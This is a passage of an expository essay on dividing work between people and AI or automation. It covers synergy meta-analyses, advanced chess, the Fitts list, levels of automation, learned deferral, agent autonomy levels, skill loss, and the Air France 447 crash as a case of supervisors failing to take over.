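Most of the experiments also treated every error as equally serious. In the example with the 95 per cent accurate model, the radiologist corrected 200 of the model's answers and wrongly overruled 285. If the corrected answers were missed tumours and the wrongly overruled ones became false alarms that a second scan could clear up, the hospital might rightly prefer the less accurate team. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that people can be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious errors. A more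 accurate team can also be the worse choice, because, as Ferrario and colleagues point out, its errors may fall more heavily on one group of patients even as its overall accuracy improves.

### Newer AI systems

The 2024 meta-analysis covers mostly older systems built for one task, and its search ended only months after GPT-4's release. Vaccaro and colleagues hoped that generative AI would make better partnerships possible. Michelle Vaccaro told MIT Sloan that people can draft, edit and rework material with generative AI, whereas earlier systems mostly completed specific tasks.

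The same three researchers tested this hope in a second meta-analysis (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). It included only experiments with generative AI, almost none of which had appeared in the first study. By 26 October 2026 they had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.53. But they did worse than the better of the two working alone, with an effect size of −0.35 (confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Excluding the most unusual experiments reduced this shortfall to 0.20.

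The two confidence intervals overlap, so there is no good evidence that partnerships have become worse, or any sign that generative AI has solved the problem. But the second estimate is less certain than the size of the collection suggests. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came with a measurement of the AI alone, which is needed to tell whether adding a person improved on the machine.

AI agents did nearly all the work of this second study, from finding papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage and had a model from a different company check another 30. That model agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions about which abstracts to keep and 83 per cent of those about full papers, and found no wrong figures. These checks were small, and different models can make the same mistakes. The study includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear,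 so few of the experiments can have used the most recent models.

Synergy was higher when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work. People also improved more on their solo performance when the AI explained its answers, although explanations had made no clear difference in the 2024 study. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these results as suggestions to test, because experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways.

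Feedback may matter more than explanations alone. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reports a new analysis of the experiments in the 2024 study. Synergy tended to appear in the few experiments where participants learned whether they had been right, especially when the AI also explained its answers. This makes sense, since a radiologist who never learns which overrides were mistakes has no way to make fewer of them. If feedback does have this effect, many experiments have underestimated what people could do with practice. But the evidence comes from only a few studies, which may have had other advantages.

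### A team that beat both partners

People and a recent language model showed clear synergy in an experiment on managing stock. For *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) had 69 people play a game in a classroom. In each period, the player decides how much of a product to order, knowing past sales, the date and a description of the product. Each sale earns a profit, and unsold goods cost money to store. Orders may arrive late or not at all.

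Every player had help from a standard formula that estimates future demand from past sales and calculates how much to order. Such formulas are precise, but this one could not know that swimwear sells better in summer or that a missing order was lost. Each participant played three games, with a different arrangement in each. Baek and colleagues also ran the formula and the language model without any person. They scored the results by profit on a common scale:

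| Who decides | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person, advised by the formula | 0.466 |
| Language model, advised by the formula | 0.482 |
| Language model, with occasional guidance from a person | 0.464 |
| Person, advised by the language model and the formula | 0.534 |

The last arrangement beat the language model alone by 0.052 and the person alone by 0.068. Both differences were statistically significant, and Baek and colleagues had registered their analysis plan in advance. People helped most when the model got the situation wrong, for example by missing that an order was lost.

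An average gain doesn't show that anyone beat both the AI model and their own unaided score, because weak players could have copied the model while strong players ignored it. No player did the same game both with and without the model, so Baek and colleagues could not check this directly and instead compared the two groups' scores. Suppose 70 per cent of players with the model score above some level, only 30 per cent of those without it do, and the model alone falls short of that level. Then at least 40 per cent of players must need the model's help to reach it, and with that help they do better than they or the model would alone. By this kind of reasoning, at least 30 to 60 per cent of people, depending on the game, beat both the model and their own unaided score.

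This is good evidence that people can still improve on a language model, and the conditions were favourable in ways that fit the other findings. The two partners were about equally good and tended to fail for different reasons. Players also saw what happened after each order, so they could learn when to trust the advice. But the experiment covered only three games. The model scored no better with occasional human guidance than without it. People improved results when they placed each order themselves, which takes the most human time.

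### Advanced chess

Chess shows what can happen to a successful partnership as the machine keeps improving. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year, in León, Spain, he played Veselin Topalov at advanced chess, a new form of the game in which players used computers. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but the computer-assisted match ended 3–3.

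In a 2010 essay, *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov explained that the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. The match showed that a machine can narrow the gap between two people, but it did not test synergy, because neither player faced a computer playing alone.

In 2005, a "freestyle" chess tournament on the website Playchess allowed any mixture of people and computers to enter. According to Kasparov, teams of people and computers dominated even the strongest machines, including Hydra, a computer built specially for chess. The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who used three computers and defeated grandmasters who also had computers.

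Kasparov concluded that weak players with a machine and a good process could beat a strong computer, and could also beat strong players with a machine and a worse process. Cramton and Stephen could not have found better moves than a grandmaster by themselves, but they were skilled at examining positions with several programs and deciding which one to believe. This let them correct errors without being experts at the game. One tournament can't show how large this advantage was, but in this one a team did beat machines that played alone.

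It is harder to say when human partners stopped improving a program's play. Gwern puts it at about 2007, but Kevin Kelly's 2014 *Wired* article, *The Three Breakthroughs That Have Finally Unleashed AI on the World*, reports that in a freestyle competition that year, teams of people and programs won 53 games and programs alone won 42. Those totals do not show how many games each side played or how powerful their computers were, so they are weak evidence that the people made the difference. A fair test would have the same program play on the same computer with and without a human partner.

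The programs have since become far stronger than any human player, and a single careless override could undo many hours of good work. If a program chose the right move in 99 positions out of 100, a partner would improve its play only if r, the share of its wrong moves the partner corrects, were more than 99 times s, the share of its right moves the partner spoils.

Correspondence chess gives players days for each move and still allows them to consult programs. Nearly all games at the highest level now end in a draw. A player may occasionally find a better move than the program does, but this will seldom change the result if the opponent's program can still hold the draw.

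## Can the work be divided once and for all?

In advanced chess, players could change whether they or the program chose the moves whenever a stronger program came out. A hospital or an airline has less freedom, because it builds the division of work into its equipment, staffing and training. Designers therefore often fix the division at the start, which is called static allocation. The best-known guide to static allocation is a list from 1951.

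### The Fitts list

The United States was planning a new system for guiding aircraft, and its Air Navigation Development Board wanted to know what research on people the work would require. Ten psychologists replied in a report that Paul Fitts edited. In it, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, compared what people and machines each did better. Staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reproduce the eleven entries of this "Fitts list" in a recent review, *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). In shortened form, they are:

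| People are better at | Machines are better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light and sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning and calculation |
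| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Taken literally, the list leads to a simple rule. Compare the two on each function, and give the function to whichever does it better.

Four of the six human advantages have gone or are in doubt. Instruments detect light and sound too faint for people to see or hear, and a laptop can store and search more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Neural networks recognise patterns such as faces. The leading AI systems now do well at inductive reasoning, or drawing a general rule from particular cases, in the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Improvisation and judgement have lasted better, since OpenAI's agents still often needed human help with longer tasks.

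The machine entries mostly still hold, but only for some machines. A language model working without a calculator sometimes makes mistakes in long multiplication that a calculator wouldn't make. A computer can erase a file completely, but nobody has an easy way to erase a single fact from a trained neural network. Designers now have to decide which machine to use as well as whether to use one.

Fitts and colleagues had allowed for some of this, since they compared people only with "present-day machines". They also warned engineers not to assume that people could monitor a complex automatic machine and take over if it broke down, and suggested having machines monitor people instead. They thought flexibility was one of the greatest advantages of including people, because a trained operator can usually adapt to new equipment, a sudden failure or an unforeseen problem. A fixed division of work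 makes this flexibility hard to plan for, since nobody can assign an unforeseen problem in advance. By 1962 Fitts himself had lost faith in the list and called the attempt "trivial and somewhat misleading".

### Levels and stages of automation

The rule of giving each function to the better performer leaves out arrangements in which both take part. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), who studied the control of undersea robots, described a range of such arrangements in ten levels. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, sets out the scale roughly as follows:

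1. The computer offers no help, and the human does everything.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. It gives the human a limited time to veto the action, then acts.
7. It acts, then informs the human.
8. It acts, and informs the human only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the human only if it decides to.
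10. It decides everything and ignores the human.

This is the single scale that Shneiderman wanted to replace with two axes. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) found a different way to refine it. They divided a task into four stages, which are acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out, and let each stage have its own level. The collision-avoidance system on an airliner shows why this is useful:

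| Stage | What happens | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The system queries the transponders of nearby aircraft to locate them | High |
| Analysing it | It calculates whether one of them will come too close | High |
| Choosing an action | It tells the pilot to climb or descend | 4 |
| Carrying it out | The pilot flies the manoeuvre | 1 |

A single number for the whole system wouldn't show that the computer does nearly all the watching and the pilot does all the flying. The first two stages get no exact number because the ten descriptions are about choosing and acting, so they fit watching only loosely. Some newer Airbus aircraft can fly the manoeuvre automatically, which changes the last stage but not the first two.

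The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System for fighter jets goes further. It takes over the controls when it detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground (National Academies, *Human-AI Teaming*, 2022). It doesn't wait for the pilot's approval, so both the choice and the action are at about level 7.

### Why a fixed division goes out of date

Suppose a hospital sorts its scans into routine and unusual ones. Of every 100 scans, 80 are routine and 20 are unusual. A new diagnostic model is better at the routine scans, and the radiologist is better at the unusual ones:

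| Who reads the scans | Routine | Unusual | All scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 95% | 70% | 90% |
| Radiologist | 88% | 85% | 87.4% |
| Model reads routine, radiologist reads unusual | 95% | 85% | 93% |

The last figure is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 85 = 93. The Fitts rule works well here because dividing the scans by type gets three more of every 100 right than using the model alone. The question is how long this division will remain a good one.

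The mix of cases can change. If an outbreak of a rare lung disease made half the scans unusual, the model alone would get only 82.5 per cent right and the radiologist alone 86.5 per cent. A hospital that had given every scan to the model because it was the better reader overall would now be relying on the less accurate one. Dividing the scans by type would still do better, at 90 per cent, but the radiologist would have to read 50 unusual scans in every 100 instead of 20.

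Conditions can also change whether a person or a machine is better at a given function. Cummings notes that cars with radar can brake much more effectively than people, but that the sensors become less reliable in rain or on roads with standing water. She concludes that designers should consider how uncertain the situation is as well as the type of task. A mining truck driving between two fixed points is a good candidate for full automation, but when she wrote, a car that had to follow a traffic officer's gestures was still a very poor one.

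People's performance changes too, often within a single day. Suppose that at the end of a night shift the radiologist gets only 65 per cent of the unusual scans right. The divided system then gets 89 per cent right overall, and the hospital would do better to give the model every scan until morning. Krinkin and Shichkina proposed passing a tired person's tasks to the machine to deal with this kind of change.

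A software update can permanently reverse the comparison. If it raises the model's accuracy on unusual scans from 70 to 90 per cent, the old division of work still gives 93 per cent accuracy overall, but the model alone now gives 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 90 = 94 per cent. The radiologist is as accurate as before, but assigning them the unusual scans now means one fewer correct reading per 100 scans.

The hospital may not discover this for some time. It would have to run the model on the scans it assigns to the radiologist, which it has no reason to do under a strict division of labour. It would also need many scans, because with 100 unusual ones, a gap between 85 and 90 per cent is hardly larger than the variation that chance typically produces. If the model's errors and the radiologist's are independent, the hospital needs about 350 unusual scans, or about 1,750 scans in all, before the gap is twice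 the variation expected from chance. By then the supplier may have updated the model again.

Moving a function to a machine also creates new work. In the example, somebody has to sort the scans before anyone reads them. If 5 of the 20 unusual scans end up in the routine pile, the model reads them with 70 per cent accuracy, and overall accuracy falls from 93 to 92.25 per cent. Cummings describes automated mining trucks that followed exactly the same tracks so often that they wore ruts in the road, making it hard for human drivers to use. Engineers had to program some variation into the trucks' steering.

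Dekker and Woods (2002) objected to the Fitts list mainly because it relies on the "substitution myth", the belief that a machine can replace a person in one part of a job and leave the rest of the job unchanged. The people who remain have to set the machine up, interpret its output and coordinate with it, and these tasks have their own difficulties. Dekker and Woods advised designers to ask how to make the machine a good team player instead of asking who does what.

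Jordan (1963) had already objected to comparing people with machines at all. To compare them, a designer has to describe the human's work in terms that also fit a machine, such as speed or error rate. But once engineers can describe a function that way, they can in principle build a machine that performs it better, so the comparison tends to lead to removing the human from the system. Jordan thought designers should treat people and machines as complementary. His argument is persuasive about what such comparisons leave out, but a designer who accepts it still has to decide whether a person or a machine should do each task, such as reading a scan.

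### In defence of the list

The list has survived these criticisms. Older and colleagues found in a 1997 review that practitioners still used it, in its original form or a variant, more than any other method. Dickerson and colleagues found few explicit references to it in the research since 1983, but saw its influence in the common advice to give machines the routine work and leave decisions to people.

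The list's defenders argue that critics have mistaken its purpose. The defenders treat it as a scientific theory of what people automate, and judge it by whether it is simple, general and roughly right. Firms do tend to automate a function once a machine can perform it better or more cheaply, starting with routine work. The list leaves out fatigue, motivation and changing circumstances, but theories that include such factors usually cover much less. For example, one group of researchers calculated a driver's mental workload from the driver's age, the car's speed and the curve of the road, then used the result to decide how long to delay dashboard messages. The method is precise, but it covers one small function and may not work outside the laboratory.

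This defence explains why the list persists, but it is less helpful to a designer, because a theory can correctly predict what firms will automate without showing that they were right to do so. The bottle factory in Wiener's example, for instance, would have fitted the theory.

The defenders make a stronger case when they say that calling people and machines a team doesn't determine what to automate. An engineer has to decide which operations the software will perform before anyone can write it. Some fixed divisions also work in situations that nobody planned for. In 2009, an Airbus A320 lost thrust in both engines after hitting birds near New York, and its captain landed it on the Hudson River. Cummings points out that in such an emergency the aircraft's computers calculate the ideal gliding speed and adjust the pitch, which pilots find hard to maintain. The computers handled stability while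 the captain chose where to land, much as on an ordinary flight.

Kaber (2018) and Endsley (2018) defended the levels of automation against the same critics. According to the National Academies, they replied that a level describes how people and machines share a function at a particular time, and that it can change during operation. They added that the levels make the term "semi-autonomous" more precise and let researchers compare how different arrangements affect people's workload and awareness. This answers the complaint that levels are static, but it only partly answers Dekker and Woods, because even a flexible level describes one function and may leave out the new work of coordinating that function with others.

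### Changing the division during operation

Systems with dynamic allocation differ in who starts a change. In adaptable automation, the user does, as when a driver switches on cruise control. In adaptive automation, the system does, as with the ground-collision system. In a hybrid arrangement, either can.

An adaptive system needs a trigger, and the National Academies list five kinds: a fixed period of time, a critical event, a drop in the person's performance, a physiological measurement, or a prediction from a model of the person. Dickerson and colleagues describe an assembly line where the trigger was performance. An algorithm first divided the work between a person and a robot according to how demanding each task was. If the person slowed down or made too many mistakes, the robot took on more tasks until the person recovered, then went back to its original share. The same approach can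 give work back to a person who has too little to do.

Physiological triggers could give an earlier warning, before mistakes appear. In *Intuitive interaction flow*, Xu, Miao and colleagues (2024) recorded the brain and muscle activity of experts and novices at work and found that skilled, intuitive action produced different patterns from slow, deliberate thinking. A machine that could recognise these patterns might avoid interrupting an expert who is working intuitively. The researchers call their results a preliminary foundation, and a system based on them would still need a way to interpret what a given pattern means for the task.

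In a nuclear power station, the trigger could be an event, such as a tube bursting in a steam generator, an example Dickerson and colleagues consider. The reactor normally shuts down automatically, and if it does not, the operator shuts it down. The operator then has to perform many steps quickly to isolate the damaged generator. Automation could take over these steps during the emergency, leaving the operator free for the harder decisions. In some reactor designs, water circulates through the core by natural convection and cools it, so neither a person nor a computer has to control the flow. The Fitts list has no column for this third possibility, designing the plant so that nobody needs to perform the function.

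When users initiate changes themselves, they know when to expect them. The National Academies cite a 2021 review by Calhoun, who found that adaptable automation, which the user adjusts, generally led to better performance and lower workload than adaptive automation, which adjusts itself. Users also preferred it, though Calhoun considered the research limited. But people most need to hand over work when they are busiest, and they may then have no time to change the settings.

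*Supporting Human-Automation Collaboration Through Dynamic Function Allocation* (Li, Sarter and colleagues, 2013) used a simulated robotic arm to compare fixed divisions of work, an adaptive system, an adaptable system and a hybrid. In the hybrid, the system normally chose the level of automation, but operators could override its choice when they had time. The hybrid improved performance and reduced workload in routine scenarios, and operators preferred it to the fixed and adaptive arrangements.

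Li and colleagues found that the hybrid's benefits came mainly from excessive use of high levels of automation, which weakens the support for the hybrid. The operators may have done better because the machine did more of the work, not because the division of work suited the situation. A fixed but highly automated system might have done as well on the routine tasks. To show that flexibility itself helps, researchers would have to compare systems that use the same amount of automation and differ only in when they use it.

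The wider literature is more favourable to dynamic allocation, perhaps too favourable. Of the 123 sources that Dickerson and colleagues reviewed, 111 discussed how to keep people involved, and all of these favoured dynamic over static allocation. Most also recommended that the human start the changes. But the count includes papers that propose designs as well as papers that test them, it leaves out research on driving, and the review has not been peer reviewed. *Function Allocation in Human-Machine Teaming* (Begum and Aqlan, 2025) describes several systems that reassign tasks according to workload, performance or trust. Much of the testing took place in simulation, and simulated operators don't show the annoyance a person might feel when a task is taken away halfway through.

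### Who may reassign a function

A system that can take a function away from a person has some authority over that person, even if it returns the function a moment later. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, argued that neither the human nor the machine should always have final authority. He gave the example of an engine that fails as an airliner accelerates for take-off. The crew can still stop on the runway if the plane is below a critical speed, but otherwise they have to take off and come back to land. If the warning comes just below that speed, the plane may be going too fast to stop safely by the time the pilot understands the warning and reacts. A computer could brake at once, so there is a good case for letting it decide in that brief interval.

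Inagaki also proposed a level between 6 and 7, often written as 6.5, at which the computer announces what it is about to do and then does it without allowing time for a veto. The announcement makes the action less surprising. At level 7, without that warning, a pilot might feel the brakes come on, wonder what had gone wrong and try to release them.

This example is a problem for anyone who, like Xu, Dainoff and colleagues, wants both dynamic allocation and a human who always makes the final decision. They could reply that people decided in advance when the machine may act, as with an airbag. This reply works if the situations are few and easy to define, like speeds on a runway, but less well if the machine acts on a judgement about the person. A car that takes control because it classifies the driver as drowsy must also determine when to give control back, and a driver who is wide awake may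 have no way to prove the car wrong.

### Learning when to defer

Designers do not have to choose the division themselves, because a model can learn when to defer to a person. For a given case x, let m(x) be the probability that the machine's best answer is right and h(x) the probability that the human's answer would be right. The most accurate policy is to pass the case to the human whenever

h(x) > m(x)

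The accuracy on each case is then the larger of the two probabilities. If the estimates of h and m are correct, the average accuracy over all cases is at least as high as that of the human or the machine alone. Dividing the hospital's scans into routine and unusual ones is a crude version of this policy with only two kinds of case.

Comparing the machine's chance of being right with the person's can lead to different decisions from passing on every case the machine is unsure about. If a model has a 60 per cent chance of reading a blurred scan correctly and the radiologist has a 50 per cent chance, the model should keep the scan despite its low confidence. If the model has a 90 per cent chance with another scan and the radiologist has a 97 per cent chance, the scan should go to the radiologist, although the model is fairly confident. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018)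 argued that a model that passes on cases based only on its own uncertainty may hand them to a person who is even less accurate on them, or biased.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train a single network to do this. They added a "defer" output alongside the possible answers. Training rewards the network for choosing the correct answer, and also for deferring on cases the human expert answered correctly. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the "defer" output reflects how likely the expert is to be right. Mozannar and Sontag proved that the network then follows the best policy, deferring in the cases where h(x) is larger.

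The hospital can account for the cost of the radiologist's time by requiring h(x) to exceed m(x) by some margin. If the margin is 5 percentage points and m(x) is 90 per cent, the model hands the scan to the radiologist when h(x) is 97 per cent but keeps it when h(x) is 93 per cent.

Researchers have often tested learned deferral with simulated experts, whose strengths they set and whose accuracy stays constant. A real radiologist improves with practice and tires at night, so the estimate of h(x) can go out of date, just as m(x) does after an update. The policy may also change the radiologist's accuracy, because someone who reads only the scans that a model finds hard sees an unrepresentative selection of patients and may lose their sense of what a normal lung looks like. The division of work can change from one scan to the next, but the rule behind it stays fixed until somebody retrains the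 model.

### Dividing work with AI agents

A diagnostic model gives one answer per scan, but an AI agent that writes software may take hundreds of actions to complete a task, including harmless ones such as reading a file and irreversible ones such as deleting a database. A person who approved every action would save little time, so users need a way to assign whole groups of actions to the agent or to themselves.

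*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: an operator who directs the work, a collaborator who shares it, a consultant whom the agent asks for advice, an approver who deals only with risky or blocked steps, or an observer who can only watch and stop the agent. Feng and colleagues stress that autonomy is a design choice separate from ability, so developers can build a very capable agent that still asks for permission. These levels describe the person's role, unlike Anthropic's scale from AL0 to AL5, which describes how much of the work its AI does. The same user might change from collaborator to approver within a day.

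Users of Claude Code seem to change roles as they gain experience. A 2026 Anthropic study found that newcomers let the agent act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newcomers. They appear to have moved from approving actions beforehand to watching and stepping in. This is an example of adaptable automation outside the laboratory, but the figures don't show whether the interruptions came at the right moments. The differences may also have arisen because experienced users gave the agent harder tasks, or because people who distrusted it stopped using it.

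Military researchers found another way for one person to direct many actions. In "playbook" control, an operator picks from a set of prepared plays, as a sports coach does, and can specify more details or leave them to the machine. The National Academies report that this reduced workload, even in some situations the plays weren't designed for, and that it worked for teams controlling several drones. Each play sets out in advance what the operator and the machine should expect. Instructions to an AI agent in ordinary language are more flexible but easier to misunderstand, because nobody has defined beforehand what "tidy up these files" allows.

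In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) treat delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility as well as work. An agent may pass part of a job to another agent, which passes part of it to a third, and by then the user may not know who has permission to do what. They suggest splitting a job until somebody can check the result of each part, and delegating only parts that can be checked. This suits software with good automatic tests. It is harder to apply to tasks such as advising a patient whether to have an operation, because nobody can check the advice until long afterwards, and splitting the decision into smaller questions may leave out what matters most to the patient.

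### Counting the skill people keep

All these methods divide the work based on current performance. But the division also affects what people will be able to do later, because they learn from the work they do. In *The generative paradox*, Trifonov and Levit (2026) propose "developmental function allocation", which treats the abilities people keep or gain as one result of the division. They focus on education, where exercises are meant to build students' abilities. In one field experiment they cite, students with unrestricted access to AI did better at mathematics while they had it and worse without it, although a tutor program with safeguards largely prevented the loss.

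The first step in Trifonov and Levit's method is to decide, before anyone starts the task, which part of the reasoning a person needs to practise. A student learning to write proofs might let AI do the typing but work out the main step themselves, with hints only when needed. The teacher then tests what the student can do without equivalent help. Trifonov and Levit would test several abilities separately: understanding a result, justifying it, noticing errors, recovering from failures and adapting to a new problem. They also distinguish ability from authority, since someone may notice a mistake but lack permission to correct it. Help that harms one person's learning may not harm another's, since an expert loses little by delegating a calculation that a beginner needs to practise.

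On accuracy alone, the hospital's updated model should read every scan, because it gets 94 per cent right and the old division only 93. But suppose that the radiologist's overall accuracy would fall from 87.4 to 70 per cent without practice, and that the radiologist has to read every scan whenever the model is out of service. The old division would then be more accurate over the year only if the model were out of service more than about 5.4 per cent of the time, or nearly 20 days, which few hospitals would tolerate.

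Less practice is easier to justify. If the radiologist read only a fifth of the unusual scans, accuracy would fall from 94 to 93.8 per cent. If that were enough to maintain the radiologist's skill, it would be worthwhile once the model was out of service for more than about four days a year. Experiments are needed to find out whether a fifth is enough. Trifonov and Levit make testable predictions in their position paper, but they do not measure how much practice people need.

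Patients might still object to having a less accurate reader for the sake of the reader's training. Dickerson and colleagues mention that baggage screeners at American airports receive training trials mixed in with their real work. A hospital could do the same with old scans whose diagnosis it already knows. No patient would get a worse reading, but the hospital would have to pay radiologists to read the practice scans.

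## Can a supervising human still notice and correct errors?

A hospital can use practice scans to test whether its radiologists still recognise a tumour. It is harder to test whether a radiologist who has watched the model read thousands of scans correctly would notice when it missed a tumour. The radiologist might overlook the error because their attention lapses late in a dull shift. They might also see a shadow on the lung but trust that the model would have flagged anything serious. Or they may look carefully and doubt the model, but have lost the skill to recognise an early tumour. A rest break might help with inattention but would not restore lost skill.

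These failures often occur together in the out-of-the-loop problem, when a supervisor takes over too late or does the wrong thing. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, link them to a loss of situation awareness, the knowledge of what a system is doing and is likely to do next.

### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic explanation of the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where designers often saw the operator as unreliable and tried to automate as much of the job as they could. They left the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which usually meant watching the machine and taking over when it failed.

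People are bad at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. She concludes that an alarm has to do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators write down the readings does not help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. (She overstates the case a little when she calls the task humanly impossible. In the best-known of these experiments, people still caught most of the signals after half an hour, though fewer than at the start.)

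Even an alert operator may be unable to tell whether the machine is right. A plant installs a computer because it makes decisions faster than a person and takes more into account, so nobody can check each decision as it happens. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the plant bought the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no good standard for judging them.

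Taking over is also difficult because manual skills fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new temperature with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects too far and overshoots again. An expert who has spent years only watching may perform like a beginner. When the temperature then swings up and down, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or their own corrections are causing the swings. They also lack an up-to-date sense of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge mentions operators of manual plants who arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who takes over in an emergency may have only seconds.

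Bainbridge adds that emergencies call for more skill than normal operation, so the people who take over should be more skilled and less busy than average, but automation tends to produce the reverse. The first supervisors of an automatic plant can usually rely on their experience of running it by hand, but their successors never get that experience. The most successful machines may need the most expensive training, because they fail too rarely for anyone to learn on the job.

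### Four minutes over the Atlantic

On 1 June 2009, Air France 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigation authority, reconstructed the flight from its recorders. The captain had gone to rest at about 2:02, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit, one to fly and the other to monitor.

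| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | Ice crystals have probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnect, and the flying pilot takes the controls and pulls the nose up. |
| 2:10:16 | The monitoring pilot says they have lost the speeds. The computers have switched to a mode that no longer prevents a stall. |
| 2:10:36 | The left-hand speed display works again, after 29 seconds. The aircraft has already lost about 50 knots by climbing. |
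| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The flying pilot applies full thrust but keeps pulling the nose up. |
| 2:11:42 | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, and the stall warning stops soon afterwards. |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea. |

In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The crew never identified the stall, although the warning had sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The warning then became misleading, because the computers rejected very low speed readings as invalid and the warning stopped without them. When the flying pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back. At least twice he responded by pulling up again, which stopped the warning.

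The pilot took the controls at once and both men soon realised that the speeds were wrong, so inattention doesn't explain the start of this sequence. BEA also found no reason to criticise how they had managed the flight path before the autopilot disconnected. But they received no message that the computers had rejected the speed measurements. They saw a rapid series of messages about the consequences, and did not connect these with the procedure they had learned for unreliable airspeed.

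The pilot may have trusted the guidance display too much and the stall warning too little. Two guidance bars on the display disappeared and came back several times, and at one stage they indicated that he should raise the nose. BEA thinks he probably followed them. He may also have doubted the stall warning, as crews in earlier incidents had done, perhaps because he believed this aircraft could not stall. BEA could not interview him, and it words these inferences cautiously.

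The evidence about skill is firmer. Pilots did not fly by hand at high altitude, where the margin between normal flight and a stall is small. Both co-pilots had practised stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, at about 10,000 feet, when they knew the warning was coming. The captain, who had nearly 11,000 flying hours, did not recognise the stall either, though he returned to the cockpit when it was probably too late. One accident cannot show how common such failures are, and other crews had lost their airspeed readings and landed safely. But this accident fits Bainbridge's account closely, because an unpractised crew suddenly had to take over the hardest task from a machine that nearly always worked.

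### What happens when automation fails in experiments

Endsley and Kiris (1995) reproduced the problem on a small scale by giving people a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that recommends decisions, and then making the program fail. People took longer to decide after the failure, and this delay was associated with poor awareness of the situation. Those who had kept more control over the decisions stayed more aware. Endsley and Kiris attributed the difference mainly to people passively processing the program's decisions instead of making their own.

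This suggests dividing the work so that the person stays active. Kaber and Endsley tested ten such divisions with 30 students, who had to eliminate coloured boxes before they reached the centre of a screen. In two of the four ten-minute trials, the computer handed everything back to the student three times, for a minute each time. Outside these handovers, students dealt with the most boxes when they made the plans and the computer carried them out, and with fewer when they shared the planning with the computer. They overlooked the most boxes when they did everything by hand, so removing the machine does not always reduce missed events. The National Academies concluded from the wider research that people are more aware under intermediate levels of automation than under full automation, but generally not aware enough to overcome the problem.

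A meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) also found that, on average, with more automation people performed better and had less work while the machine functioned, but coped worse when it failed. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. People were most likely to cope worse with failures once the machine moved from analysing information to choosing what to do.

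The lumberjack effect does not mean that more automation makes a system less safe overall. If automation fails with probability f, and the supervisor recovers from a share c of the failures, the accident rate is

f × (1 − c)

Suppose an autopilot fails on one flight in 1,000 and pilots recover nine times in ten, which gives one accident in 10,000 flights. A better autopilot fails on one flight in 10,000, but the pilots have less practice and recover only half the time. That gives one accident in 20,000 flights, so flying is twice as safe even though the pilots are much worse at recovering. But if the pilots had originally recovered 99 times in 100, the old accident rate would have been one in 100,000 flights, and the better autopilot would have made flying five times as dangerous. An airline needs to know both how often the autopilot fails and how often pilots recover, and the recovery rate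 is hard to measure because real failures are rare.

### Seeing the danger and trusting the machine

Many safety systems check where a driver is looking, which helps only if the driver would act on what they saw. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which drivers supervised a highly reliable semi-autonomous car on a test track for 30 minutes. The vehicle in front then changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag in the road. Almost 30 per cent of the drivers let the car drive straight into the object, according to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*.

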